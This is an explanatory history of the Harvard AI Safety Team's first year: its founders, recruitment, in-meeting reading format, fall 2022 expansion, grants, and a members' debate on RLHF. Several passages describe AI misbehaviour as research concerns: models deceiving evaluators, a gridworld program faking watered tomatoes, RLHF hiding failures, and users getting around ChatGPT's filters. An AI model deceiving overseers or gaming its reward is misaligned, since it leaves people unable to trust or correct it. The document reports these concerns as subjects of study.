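# The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST): its founding in 2022 and how it was first organized

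## Who started the Harvard AI Safety Team, and why?

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), later renamed the AI Safety Student Team, is a student group at Harvard University that tries to draw technically strong students into AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Xander Davies, then a computer science undergraduate, started it with a few other organizers in spring 2022. At first, about 15 students read research papers together over a weekly dinner. Within a year, the group had an office, a large introductory course and a sister group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA).

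Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Machine learning (ML) is the technique behind current AI, in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to find and act on the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members came to see advanced AI as the largest existential risk. One of their standard texts is *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a one in ten chance of extinction from unaligned AI in the next century.

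The main events of the first year were these:

- Spring 2022: Davies and the other organizers start HAIST, about three months before they announce it.
- 30 June 2022: Davies announces the group online, reports more than 15 active members and urges other universities to start similar groups.
- Fall 2022: HAIST expands quickly and begins to share organizers and programs with MAIA.
- 2 December 2022: the organizers of both groups publish a joint account of the semester, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.
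- 22 March 2023: Makanaka Nyandoro reports in The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, that HAIST has 35 members from Harvard and MIT, plus roughly 50 other students in its fellowship program.

Organizers wrote most of what has been published about that year. The newspaper's reporters were outsiders, but they relied largely on what members told them.

### Founders and organizers

In June 2022 Davies wrote that he had "helped start" the group and that it would not have happened without Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and someone he identified as Nikola. Later accounts divide the credit differently. The Harvard Crimson called Davies the group's director and founder. Eight days later, *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a feature by Scott and Wall-Feng in the same newspaper, named both Davies and Pollack as founders. *Xander Davies*, a short profile by MATS, a training program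 for AI safety researchers, says he "founded and led" the team.

Davies is a founder by every account. Pollack also has a good claim to be called one, because two reporters described her that way and the way Davies thanked her is consistent with it. No one has called Levin or Nikola a founder in print, although Davies clearly considered them more than helpers.

These three had close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $75,000 to support Pollack's work organizing the EA community at Harvard, as part of its effort to get more people working on global catastrophic risks. Levin has been co-president of Harvard EA and directed AI policy programs at both HAIST and MAIA. "Nikola" is probably Nikola Jurkovic, who was president of Harvard's undergraduate EA group by March 2023, but the only evidence for this is the matching first name and a shared circle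 of people. Davies also thanked Juan Gil and Worldline for the group's early funding, and Jack Ryan for leading a retreat in the spring.

In June 2022 Davies thanked Max Nadeau twice, once as a guest lecturer and once for comments on a draft. By March 2023 Nadeau was HAIST's deputy director and was making statements to the press with Davies. He must have become an organizer between those dates, and it would be wrong to list him as a co-founder. *Max Nadeau*, a staff biography from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mentions that he organized educational and residency programs for people entering the field, but doesn't date them.

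By the end of 2022, the work had spread well beyond the first organizers, and more than a dozen people were each putting in over ten hours a week. According to the December 2022 update, Sam Marks organized the introductory reading groups, Oam Patel ran a program that paired students with research mentors, Naomi Bashkansky organized weekly socials, and Levin ran two retreats with Kuhan Jeyapragasan. Davies wrote most of the emails and messages that advertised the programs. He, Levin, Jeyapragasan and a fourth organizer, Alexandra, had just formed the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit to support student groups in the area.

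### The case for a separate group

Davies told The Harvard Crimson that he encountered arguments that increasingly powerful AI might seriously endanger humanity after he began doing machine learning research. He wanted HAIST to give other students the "intellectual community" he had lacked when he was new to AI safety.

He gave that account a year after the founding, when ChatGPT had already made AI risk a mainstream subject. The reasons he gave in June 2022 were less personal. He argued that preventing catastrophic accidents from AGI might be one of the most important problems of the time. He also said the organizers believed that the field had room for many more researchers and that undergraduates with technical training were especially well placed to start careers in it, but he did not argue for these two points at length.

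Davies was alarmed that AI was becoming more useful and more trusted while researchers made little progress on understanding how it worked or getting it to behave as intended. He told Scott and Wall-Feng that he did not think the AI of the day was about to cause a disaster, but he cited how easily users got around ChatGPT's filters as an example of the problem. He and Nadeau wrote in their joint statement that the most advanced systems still confidently asserted falsehoods and wrote insecure code, and that more powerful ones might learn to deceive the people who evaluate them.

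Harvard already had people working on AI safety before HAIST. In mid-2022, most AI safety activity at universities took place within effective altruism (EA) groups. An organizer elsewhere counted about 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities that June, and most of them were EA clubs, including Harvard's. The usual way into EA at Harvard was the Arete Fellowship, a seven-week discussion program with a different topic each week. It covers global health in week two and longtermism, the view that the interests of future people count as much as those of people alive now, in week five. A student interested mainly in neural networks had to spend several weeks on other topics first.

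Davies thought a group devoted to AI safety would have a more focused mission and could make a different pitch. It could also be what he called a "bigger tent", because members could join for different reasons, such as worry about extinction or interest in the technical problems. He wanted both kinds of members, so HAIST's website and meetings focused on research, with little general discussion of existential risk. He also expected that students who read and did research would gain skills and credibility that could get them technical jobs, and that a group that worked on a frightening problem would be a healthier place than one that only talked about it.

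Some outside evidence supports the idea that EA's breadth put students off. Harold Klapper, who had taken part in a Harvard EA fellowship, complained to Scott and Wall-Feng that a movement obliges people to "buy into the whole thing", and that this leads to bizarre conclusions. Zazie Huml had nearly the opposite complaint. Huml wanted to work on global health, found that Harvard EA was then interested only in longtermism and AI, and at first concluded that it was the wrong community. A separate AI group could in principle have served both better, though neither was talking about HAIST.

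A separate organization may not have been necessary to get the benefit. In the same spring, an EA club at Georgia Tech ran an AI safety reading group for 33 people, about 30 of whom had not been involved with the club before. This suggests that the topic attracts new people even when an EA club runs the group.

HAIST's independence was also only partial. Scott and Wall-Feng reported that it was not an EA organization, but that national EA philanthropies funded it and many members of Harvard EA worked with it. Most of its first members came from earlier outreach on existential risk, which included book giveaways, reading groups and dinners. So when Davies announced the group, the organizers had hardly tried the new pitch on the students it was designed for. The better test came in the fall, when HAIST advertised to computer science and mathematics students in general. In the December 2022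 update, the organizers judged that leading with the technical interest of alignment had worked well and that other groups should do the same. They had no comparison group, so this is their impression.

The founders said they started the group out of concern about catastrophe, but they advertised it as interesting research, which is a little awkward. It would be unfair to call this a bait and switch, because they were open about it in public and the introductory course covered the risks at length. Still, students who joined for the puzzles were joining a group that aimed to change its members' careers.

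### The funnel

Davies described HAIST's route to impact as a funnel. Many students enter at the top, fewer go on to each later stage, and those who come out at the end are working safety researchers. He planned programs for three stages in the fall of 2022.

The first was an introduction similar to AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading-group curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Students would learn why people worry about advanced AI and what research exists. The second was intensive ML engineering training for already committed members, with MLAB, a bootcamp from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, as one model. After that, teams of one to three students would do research projects under the HAIST name, probably with PhD students as advisers. Davies used the announcement to look for advisers and offered to pay them.

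He tried to match these programs to particular research jobs, rather than to what he called an "amorphous safety researcher", because different jobs require different skills and credentials. He borrowed the breakdown of jobs from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. For example, someone who runs experiments on neural networks has to be able to build and debug them. A bootcamp helps with that, but it helps much less for someone who wants to work on theory. Aiming at particular jobs also makes failure easier to see, because an organizer can check whether a program prepared anyone for the job it was supposed to lead to.

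In 2022, HAIST's stated aim was limited to technical careers, although it was already running reading groups on AI policy by that fall. Its mission is now to reduce catastrophic risks from AI through "research, education, and capacity building", according to AI Safety Student Team at Harvard's *Our Mission*.

A funnel of this kind can look productive while achieving little. Effective altruists use the term "counterfactual impact" for the difference between what happens when someone acts and what would have happened anyway. By that standard, a member becoming a safety researcher is a success for HAIST only to the extent that HAIST made it more likely. This is a particular problem for the first cohort, because the organizers had picked people they knew to be interested in AI safety and had asked for members who were considering careers in alignment. Some of them might well have become safety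 researchers without the club.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Davies himself raised the most serious objection to HAIST, which was that students it introduced to AI might go on to build dangerous systems or do research that leads to the deployment of harmful ML models. Extra talent in the field could also bring AGI sooner and leave less time to make it safe, which he said "carries serious risks". He also recognized that HAIST might make AGI a much more prominent topic at Harvard, with effects that were hard to foresee.

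He cited the order of HAIST's programs as an example of how the group was reducing the first danger. HAIST would aim its skill-building at students who had already completed an introduction at the level of AGISF, which necessarily covers the risks from unaligned AGI. Students would spend weeks on the reasons for caution before HAIST taught them to train models.

This could help by persuading some students who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, and by leading students with no interest in safety to leave early. One organizer said in December 2022 that AGISF opens with several weeks on safety, so people who don't care about it tend to drop out before the technical material. The organizer thought most of that material was unlikely to advance AI capabilities anyway.

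The safeguard had gaps, though, and some were visible within six months. The same organizer wrote that many of the people drawn to HAIST's research program seemed excited about AI but not much concerned with safety, and the sequence should have screened these people out. The December 2022 update advertised an ML bootcamp, planned for January 2023, for students who were interested in AI safety and had little ML experience. It did not mention finishing an introductory course, although the organizers may have considered that when they chose among applicants. They also planned to move technical material earlier in the introductory course, because many participants had left before reaching the parts that others liked best. That is a sensible way to keep people, but it weakens the filter, because some of those who stay for the technical material will be people the early weeks were supposed to screen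 out.

A deeper problem is that knowing about a risk does not stop people from adding to it. Nadeau told The Harvard Crimson that competition might push companies to release dangerous models early, even though many of their leaders acknowledged extremely high levels of risk. A student could likewise accept the arguments about risk and still take a job at one of these companies.

The best defense of HAIST on this point, though Davies did not make it in the announcement, is that a club's bootcamp adds only a little to the supply of ML engineers, because Harvard students can take courses in machine learning. Serious discussion of how AI might go wrong was much harder to find on campus in 2022. If that is right, HAIST influenced its members' priorities more than their skills, and its net effect on safety was probably positive. This is a guess, because nobody has published a count of how many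 early members went on to work on capabilities instead.

Teaching the risks first does not address the other worry, that HAIST would raise the profile of AGI at Harvard. New students heard about AGI from the group mainly through its introductory course, so a bigger course reached more of them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, any effect the club had on how much Harvard talked about AI became very hard to detect.

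## How did the first group find members and run its meetings?

Almost everything known about how HAIST recruited its first members and what they did each week comes from Davies's June 2022 announcement, which is enthusiastic but describes the steps in enough detail to follow.

### Recruitment

Before HAIST was founded, organizers spent a full semester on outreach about existential risk that was not aimed mainly at programmers. They handed out *The Precipice*, a book that covers nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics as well as AI. *The Precipice Fellowship*, the fall 2023 version of Harvard Effective Altruism's course on the book, invited students from every field of study.

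By spring 2022, Harvard had a fair number of committed people to recruit from. Levin (2022) wrote in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* that 50 people registered for Harvard EA's spring retreat and about 32 came. The organizers didn't try to bring in EA professionals, partly because they already had plenty of excited students. Nobody has published how many of those students later joined HAIST, but a pool that size could have supplied a club of 15 without any recruiting from outside it.

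The organizers then sent individual emails to people they knew were interested in AI safety, most of whom had read *The Precipice*, finished the Arete Fellowship or taken part in AGISF. The organizers followed up with each person, and nearly everyone joined.

Davies didn't say how many emails the organizers sent. The number was probably small, since the group had about 15 active members at the end, and the high acceptance rate mostly shows that the organizers knew whom to ask. Davies credited the earlier outreach with a large part of HAIST's success, because it had given them people to invite.

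### The admission filter

To join, a student had to be "considering career in alignment", which Davies called a rough filter. This requirement concerned motivation rather than knowledge, so members arrived with very different preparation. Someone from the Arete Fellowship might have spent only a week or two on AI, while someone who had finished AGISF would have studied Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which aims to give a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and the main lines of research on it but does not try to teach programming or machine learning.

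Davies found that these differences caused little trouble. Well-chosen papers are useful to read at most levels, and members who knew more got practice explaining difficult ideas to interested newcomers. He cared more that everyone took the topic seriously, which he thought mattered both for the meetings and for building a community. He advised other groups to set a similar bar even if that meant starting with about five people.

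That seems like good advice for a discussion group. Five people are enough for a conversation, but one or two who come only for the free dinner can spoil it. The drawback is that hardly anyone in the group doubts the premise. A student who thought the danger was overblown but would have enjoyed arguing about the papers did not qualify. Davies's "bigger tent" included people with different motives, but they all had to be willing to consider the same career.

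Davies reported in June that nearly all the active members were seriously considering careers in AI safety. Since this had been more or less the requirement for joining, it shows at most that members stayed interested through the spring.

### A Monday meeting

Members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30. They ate dinner and talked, read silently for about an hour, and discussed what they had read. The organizers printed most of the readings, and nobody had to prepare beforehand.

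Reading groups more commonly assign the material in advance. In the standard version of AGISF that spring, participants did about two and a half hours of readings and exercises each week before a 90-minute discussion. Busy students who haven't done the reading have little to contribute and may skip the meeting. HAIST avoided this problem by not assigning reading in advance. It asked for only two hours a week, including a meal that members would have had to eat anyway, and met in a convenient location. The format also saved the organizers work, because they could plan a useful meeting just by picking some papers.

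Another of Davies's reasons was that it felt good to sit in a room of peers quietly reading about alignment. Some members also preferred paper to a screen.

The main drawback is that people read less. An hour is enough for a blog post or a short paper, but a long technical paper can take an afternoon. People also read at different speeds. When HAIST later used the format in its introductory course, slower readers took about 1.5 times as long as faster ones, according to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, a January 2023 post about that course. At that ratio, if the slowest reader needs the full hour, the fastest finishes 20 minutes early.

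That same spring, HAIST also ran an AGISF reading group with take-home readings. Davies and Sam Marks came to prefer having participants read during meetings. They thought participants understood more, had better discussions and seemed more energetic, possibly because they no longer rushed through the material just before a meeting and could ask questions as soon as something confused them. But they were comparing the spring group with the following fall's introductory groups, which had different participants and a revised curriculum, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Reading during meetings also ensured that everyone had done the reading before the discussion. By fall 2023, Harvard Effective Altruism was doing the same in its course on *The Precipice*, with the first of two hours set aside for reading.

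The reasons for HAIST's success helped change Levin's mind about what student groups should do. In April 2022 Levin argued that retreats were far more effective than ordinary programs, because students in classroom-like settings tend to engage with ideas intellectually without acting on them. Levin withdrew that recommendation in August 2023, having come to think that groups should mainly help people learn and give them a welcoming place to work and talk. Levin had helped start HAIST and was not a neutral judge, but the reversal of a published view still carries some weight.

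The spring trial was short. If HAIST was exactly three months old when Davies announced it, it began around the end of March, which would leave only a handful of Mondays before Harvard's spring classes ended in late April. But the group covered several topics and heard from five guest lecturers, so Davies may have been rounding.

### What the members read

Davies listed these topics from the first semester, among others:

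- Overviews of the alignment field, which explain who is working on which problems and why.
- Interpretability of transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other language models, and interpretability researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its output by studying what happens inside it. The group also had talks from Anthropic, an AI company, and Redwood Research.
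- Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also provided a talk. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know about the theft while the people watching the screen do not. The problem is how to train the AI to tell them, when they would give equally good marks to an answer that simply matched what they saw.
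- Gridworlds, which are very simple game boards for testing whether a learning program behaves safely. In one of them, a program earns points for tomatoes that look watered. It can water them, or it can step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered.

Davies said this was never meant to be a curriculum, and that the choice of content probably mattered less than getting everyone together to learn something. He also thought the meetings would probably have failed if the leaders and a few core members had not already known the field, perhaps to the level of AGISF. These views are compatible because the choice among good papers may not matter much, but someone still has to be able to tell which papers are good.

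HAIST continued to choose its members' readings informally. In a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one organizer explained that someone would usually message the group chat about a paper they wanted to read, often one from the past week or so. The organizer did not think the method was especially good and said they had been lucky that it mostly worked.

### Getting people to come back

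Davies guessed that a fair amount of HAIST's success came from small things. He personally contacted most members before most meetings, especially those he thought might not come, and asked people to tell him if they would miss a week. He made sure the food was good. He made nice slides and booked a fancy room so that the meetings would feel well run and legitimate. Between the Monday meetings, members shared news, thoughts and worries about AI safety in a Messenger chat and a Slack channel.

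Any student club could do these things, and they make it harder to tell how much the silent reading contributed, since some members may have come mainly because Davies had messaged them that afternoon. One person can keep sending such messages to 15 people, but probably not to 100.

He was less enthusiastic about guest lectures, which he considered fun but unnecessary. He thought that reading silently and then discussing the material set a high standard, which a lecture would not necessarily beat. The lectures were valuable mostly because they showed newer members that the people who work on AI safety are real. An undergraduate in 2022 could easily read a good deal about alignment without ever meeting anyone who worked on it professionally.

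### Would it have worked without the earlier outreach?

Davies presented HAIST as a research group partly because he thought this would attract members. In the spring, though, members mostly read other people's research, and HAIST had found most of them through programs about existential risk, a subject it did not emphasize.

One reader of the announcement had previously recommended "nerdsniping", which means attracting technically minded people with a problem too interesting to leave alone, but had become unsure that it worked. The reader saw HAIST as encouraging evidence but suspected that the approach might have succeeded only because the standard outreach came first, and asked Davies how things would have gone without it. Nobody answered in the thread.

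That December, the organizer who described the informal choice of readings was advising a new group at the University of Southern California. The organizer thought that most of the value of HAIST's member meetings came from getting people who already shared the concern to read and talk together, and that a group without people who were convinced of the risk and had roughly an AGISF background would do better with a more structured reading group. If that is right, HAIST should have started with an introductory course and left the Monday meetings for later if it had not done the earlier outreach.

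Some evidence from other campuses suggests that the technical pitch can attract people with no preparation. The Georgia Tech club whose reading group drew about 30 newcomers had advertised cutting-edge AI research and offered a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. Afterward, about 15 of the participants planned to work in AI safety. *The Tree of Life*, a mid-2022 plan for a new alignment group at Stanford, drew heavily on Davies's ideas and described a similar experience on a smaller scale at Stanford's EA group. After the EA group's organizers sent cold emails advertising a speaker on AI alignment, many students they had never met came to their Monday dinners. Some of those interested in alignment had heard of the group's introductory EA course and decided not to apply.

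It is much easier for a student to attend a free dinner or a beginners' course than to pass HAIST's filter, so these cases mainly show that the pitch can attract beginners. In HAIST's first spring, most members probably came through the earlier outreach, though the research focus may have helped to keep them.

An organizer who wants to copy the group on a campus with no previous outreach has nobody to send the individual emails to, and may not know the field well enough to choose the papers. *The Tree of Life* similarly warns that Stanford's much larger plan is probably not advisable for newer communities without either an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers. HAIST's spring version needed far less labor, since it consisted mostly of one meeting a week, but it also depended on an established community.

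Money for dinners and printing was probably easier to find. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Open Philanthropy was keen to fund AI safety student groups. Students anywhere who lacked the background could apply to learn it through AGISF online, though this took time. Five who had finished the course and wanted to continue would have met Davies's suggested minimum.

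## How did HAIST expand in fall 2022?

Over about three months in fall 2022, HAIST grew from one weekly reading group into two organizations with courses, research projects and retreats. The fullest account is by organizers of HAIST and MAIA, who assessed their own work in a 2 December post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of that forum, lists seven authors: Davies, Marks, Levin, Nadeau, Bashkansky and two people who used the names kaivu and leni. Oam Patel was apparently the eighth, since a summary of that week's posts also credits Patel, and a note under another copy of the post gives the total as eight.

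### From one group to two

According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the original group of about 15 already included some MIT students. By December the MIT students had their own organization, MAIA, which held separate member meetings but still shared an introductory course, a research program, retreats and several organizers with HAIST.

MAIA had a harder first semester. It started its programs later in the term, ran no advanced meetings for committed members until near the end, and had no office, so its meetings moved around MIT's classrooms. The organizers suspected that some of this explained why MAIA lost more participants than HAIST did.

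In June, Davies had planned to run an introductory course, ML engineering training and student research at the same time that fall. More than 230 people applied for the course, which HAIST called the intro fellowship, and more of them were strong than the organizers had expected. The organizers accepted about 130, and teaching them took up most of their attention. The engineering training was postponed to a bootcamp in January 2023, and the research program did not start until late October.

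The organizers called this change "mostly intentional" but worried about making the same choice every semester. The large number of applicants was probably not the only cause. The organizers had recruited most of the course's discussion leaders over the summer but had no plans for a research program until late, so only the course was ready to grow in September.

Growth also strained the organizers. Several worked on the groups nearly full-time, but they sometimes did not know who was responsible for what and duplicated each other's work.

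### Outreach

HAIST and MAIA advertised on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. They also wrote to undergraduate majors, graduate programs and related student clubs. Davies worked hard on the wording and changed it for each audience. As in the spring, the messages presented alignment first as an unusually interesting technical problem and second as a morally important one.

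The organizers also recruited through personal networks. Students in hard technical classes often do problem sets together, and these study groups overlap with groups of friends and research collaborators. The organizers found members who were well connected in these networks, asked them for advice on strategy, and had them recommend the programs to their peers, preferably by direct message. A student might see a notice on a class mailing list and then hear from a friend who planned to apply.

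The number of applications is good evidence that the outreach as a whole worked. Students applied before ChatGPT was released, so the later surge of public interest in AI cannot explain the number. But HAIST used mailing lists, personal messages and the technical pitch at the same time, and nobody has published figures on how applicants heard about the course. The personal messages may have mattered more than the pitch. If so, a new group with no members in the right classes would benefit less from copying the pitch's wording.

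Recruiting through friends also favors well-connected students, so a talented student who worked alone was less likely to get a message. The organizers may have accepted this drawback because they were looking for the "most promising" technical students.

### The intro fellowship

Sam Marks ran the course, which had 13 weekly reading groups of about ten people each. Participants included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science.

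The facilitators who led the reading groups were unusually well qualified for a student club. All but one of the facilitators at the two organizations had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and others had finished their PhDs or worked as full-time researchers. One organizer wrote that Davies was the only facilitator who was neither a PhD student nor working full-time on AI safety. The organizers thought the facilitators' experience improved the discussions and made the program more credible. It also meant that most undergraduate members could not lead a group, which is the usual next step at many clubs after the introductory course.

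Marks started from Ngo's AGISF curriculum instead of writing a new one, and the organizers thought anything they made from scratch would probably have been significantly worse. They changed the readings as they went. Some groups met early in the week and others later, so the organizers could see how the early groups responded to a text. If people were not getting much out of it, they gave the later groups a clearer explanation of the same topic, or occasionally a different topic. They sometimes gave groups different readings and compared the results.

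This is an easy way to improve a course, but it works only with several groups that meet on different days. It was a rough experiment because the groups also differed in their members and facilitators. The organizers thought better readings helped keep people engaged, but they did not publish the comparisons.

HAIST and MAIA changed the format of AGISF more than its content. The standard course took about four hours a week, most of it homework. HAIST and MAIA moved all the required reading into the meetings, as HAIST had done on Mondays in the spring, and held more meetings and made them longer. They then shortened the course again when they revised it for other groups.

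| Version | Meetings | Required reading | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AGISF | 7 of 1.5 hours | At home | About 28 hours |
| HAIST and MAIA, fall 2022 | 10 of 2 hours | In the meeting | 20 hours |
| Plan in December 2022 | 9 of 2 hours | In the meeting | 18 hours |
| Published in January 2023 | 8 of 2 hours | In the meeting | 16 hours |

Although the meetings grew longer, the course as a whole took much less of a participant's time. The published version saved time by dropping projects and some topics, including AI governance and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from how they behave. It also used shorter texts, most of which took no more than 20 minutes to read. Ngo helped substantially with the revision. The published version was a cleaned-up form of what the two groups had taught, so apparently nobody had yet run exactly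 that course.

#### A typical meeting

On Mondays in the spring, members had read for about an hour and then talked. In the intro fellowship's two-hour meetings, participants instead read one printed text silently, discussed it, and then moved on to the next. If a paper was long or difficult, the facilitator could pause the reading partway through to discuss what people had read so far.

Reading speeds still differed by a factor of about 1.5. If a meeting has three texts and the slowest reader needs 20 minutes for each, the fastest finishes each in about 13 minutes and then waits about seven. HAIST usually waited for everyone and handed out optional further readings in the meantime. Short texts help because several short waits are easier to bear than one long one.

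For groups with especially slow readers, Marks and Davies suggested starting the discussion before everyone had finished and encouraging the slow readers to look at the next week's texts beforehand. This is reasonable, but it reintroduces homework for the participants who find reading hardest.

Facilitators also had to keep track of time. Participants read the texts during the meeting rather than as homework, so a discussion that ran over left less time for the next text. Facilitators had to be willing to cut people off, or decide that a conversation was good enough to justify skipping a reading. Marks wrote them a guide with suggested discussion times and advice on what to drop first.

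#### Was it better than homework?

Marks and Davies thought so, having tried take-home readings in the spring. The organizers had heard that two hours might tire people out but saw no sign of it, possibly because switching between reading and talking kept everyone alert.

Marks and Davies acknowledged that the fall course's better-run meetings, strong facilitators and high bar for admission also mattered. They did not know whether the format would work online.

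The order of topics worked less well. Many participants said their favorite part was the recent interpretability research, such as work on circuits, the small groups of connected parts inside a neural network that carry out a particular task. The course did not reach this research until weeks seven and eight, and the organizers wanted to move it and other technical material earlier. However, the participants who praised it were those who had stayed that long, and those who left might not have liked it as much.

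An organizer at the University of Southern California commented on the update that their group had mixed AGISF with material from ML Safety Scholars, a more practical course that requires some ML skills and includes coding projects. The students seemed to prefer the ML Safety Scholars material, especially the coding. But a good number were still not convinced that AGI threatened human survival, and the organizer planned to add more discussion of that. A HAIST organizer replied that HAIST had not really considered ML Safety Scholars and probably should have. The group had been treating discussion and coding as separate programs, and only the discussion program got much attention that fall.

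### The office and the money

HAIST's first known funding came from Juan Gil and Worldline, whom Davies thanked in June 2022 without giving an amount. Open Philanthropy later recommended $250,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, to rent and refurbish a temporary office for HAIST for one year. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*, dates the grant to August 2022. HAIST had reported only a little over 15 active members in June, so Open Philanthropy apparently expected the group to grow.

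Kaleem Ahmid, Frances Lorenz and Madhu Sriram helped open the office. HAIST held almost all of its meetings there, and members used it for their own work and weekly socials. The organizers believed that the office led to many more conversations between members and newcomers, and made the group seem more professional. They saw MAIA's trouble without an office as further evidence that an office helped, although MAIA's late start makes that comparison hard to interpret.

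A later grant of $151,678 paid for a lease on office space for HAIST. Open Philanthropy said the grant followed support in February 2023. It was probably made in March, because *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Harvard AI Safety Team*, Good Ventures' record of a November 2023 grant, mentions support in March. Good Ventures, a foundation, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.

Open Philanthropy also funded a different office in Harvard Square through two much larger grants, neither of which was for HAIST. It recommended the first, for $8,875,000, in the same month as HAIST's first office grant and to the same recipient. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space*, that money was for a five-year lease and refurbishment, to give about 50 people at EA-affiliated organizations and related projects somewhere to work. Open Philanthropy's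 *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space* records another $7,644,020 for the office in April 2023.

These are the grants that went to the two student groups and closely related programs. All but the first went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI).

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | HAIST's temporary office | Open Philanthropy |
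| January 2023 | $284,629 | ML bootcamps, and a student research program at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Lease on an office for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | $143,751 | Office for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including support for both groups | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | HAIST's education and outreach | Good Ventures |
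| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of both groups | Good Ventures |

They add up to about $3.55 million. Some of that paid for things beyond the two clubs, such as a bootcamp in Berkeley, and most of it came after HAIST's first year.

### Programs for committed members

The Research Fellows program paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance. Because it started in late October, most students did not get much research done that semester. One organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects, with one to three students on each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The students had published nothing by December.

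The same organizer thought the program was mostly training. The exceptions were a few projects in which mentors had in effect taken on a research assistant for something they were already working on. When pitching some of the other projects, the organizer had told students that they would learn how to do research but that the results were unlikely to be useful for alignment. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023, HAIST's projects included new methods for detecting anomalous behavior by AI and an attempt to find which components of a system produce a particular behavior. It is unclear whether these projects began in the fellows program.

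The organizer ranked research as the best next step for a technically skilled graduate of the intro fellowship, followed by further ML training, then reading groups and outreach. HAIST's priorities that fall had been nearly the reverse. The organizer also advised groups without experienced mentors to skip research and teach ML skills, which was almost as valuable and much easier to do well. HAIST had better mentors than most clubs, but it had put off this training.

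Longstanding members did not get much out of the expansion. Most were too busy for the research program and not qualified to facilitate, so apart from the retreats, the weekly meeting was still the main activity open to them. The smaller activities included Eric Michaud's reading group at MAIA on the science of deep learning, which tries to explain why neural networks learn as well as they do. The group attracted fewer new people than the organizers had hoped, but its eight or so regulars found it a good source of research ideas. The two organizations also ran two small reading groups on AI governance, started a forecasting group, and hosted question-and-answer sessions with researchers, including Ngo and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability.

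### The debate about RLHF

In November, HAIST considered whether research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does more good than harm, a question that divided its members. In RLHF, people typically compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output people will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

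The question mattered because members would soon graduate and have to choose between jobs. The organizers asked LessWrong's readers for arguments on both sides. By their test, an optimist was someone who would pay to press a button that creates a new person who can do only RLHF research. Such an optimist could still think other work was more important, such as preventing a model from learning a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

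The optimists thought that several ways of improving RLHF were worth pursuing:

- Researchers could make the reward model harder to fool, for example by asking people about the most informative cases.
- They could let people explain in words what is wrong with an output, instead of only picking the better of two.
- They could help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. In one proposal, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
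- They could modify the training so that it produces more cautious systems.

Pessimists replied that none of this fixes the basic problem. A model trained to get high ratings learns to get high ratings, which is not the same as doing what people want, and the difference matters more as the model becomes more capable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They also doubted that debate and similar methods would work on difficult tasks. Their third argument was that RLHF hides bad behavior, which makes people take alignment less seriously. One reader thought this left out the main point, which is that developers improve a system by noticing what is wrong with it, and they can't notice a failure that training has hidden.

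Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can learn to judge outputs they do not fully understand. If they can, they will catch more hidden failures, and the pessimists' case becomes much weaker. Otherwise, better RLHF may mostly produce models that are better at looking good. Along these lines, one of the mixed positions the organizers described was that most RLHF research did net harm unless there was a breakthrough in human oversight.

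Members were to read in small groups on 8 November and write down exactly where they disagreed. A week later they would debate those points and try to reach agreement, with polls before and after to see whether opinions had changed. Writing down the disagreements first was a good idea because it stops people from arguing about different things. But the polls could measure only whether members had converged, and friends who eat together every week may converge for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

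When a reader suggested that the two sides write a joint summary, an organizer doubted that any member would do it. By December the debate had taken place and Adam Jermyn was leading work on a summary. Neither the summary nor the poll results seem to have been published, so it is not known whether anyone changed their mind. About two weeks after the planned debate, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

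### A nonprofit to support both groups

Davies, Levin and their two co-founders announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit, on the same day as the joint update. It aimed to increase the number of talented people working on AI risk by supporting research, outreach and infrastructure around Boston, for governance as well as alignment. Their announcement listed offices, advanced programs, research, community events, and internships and jobs as areas with room for improvement.

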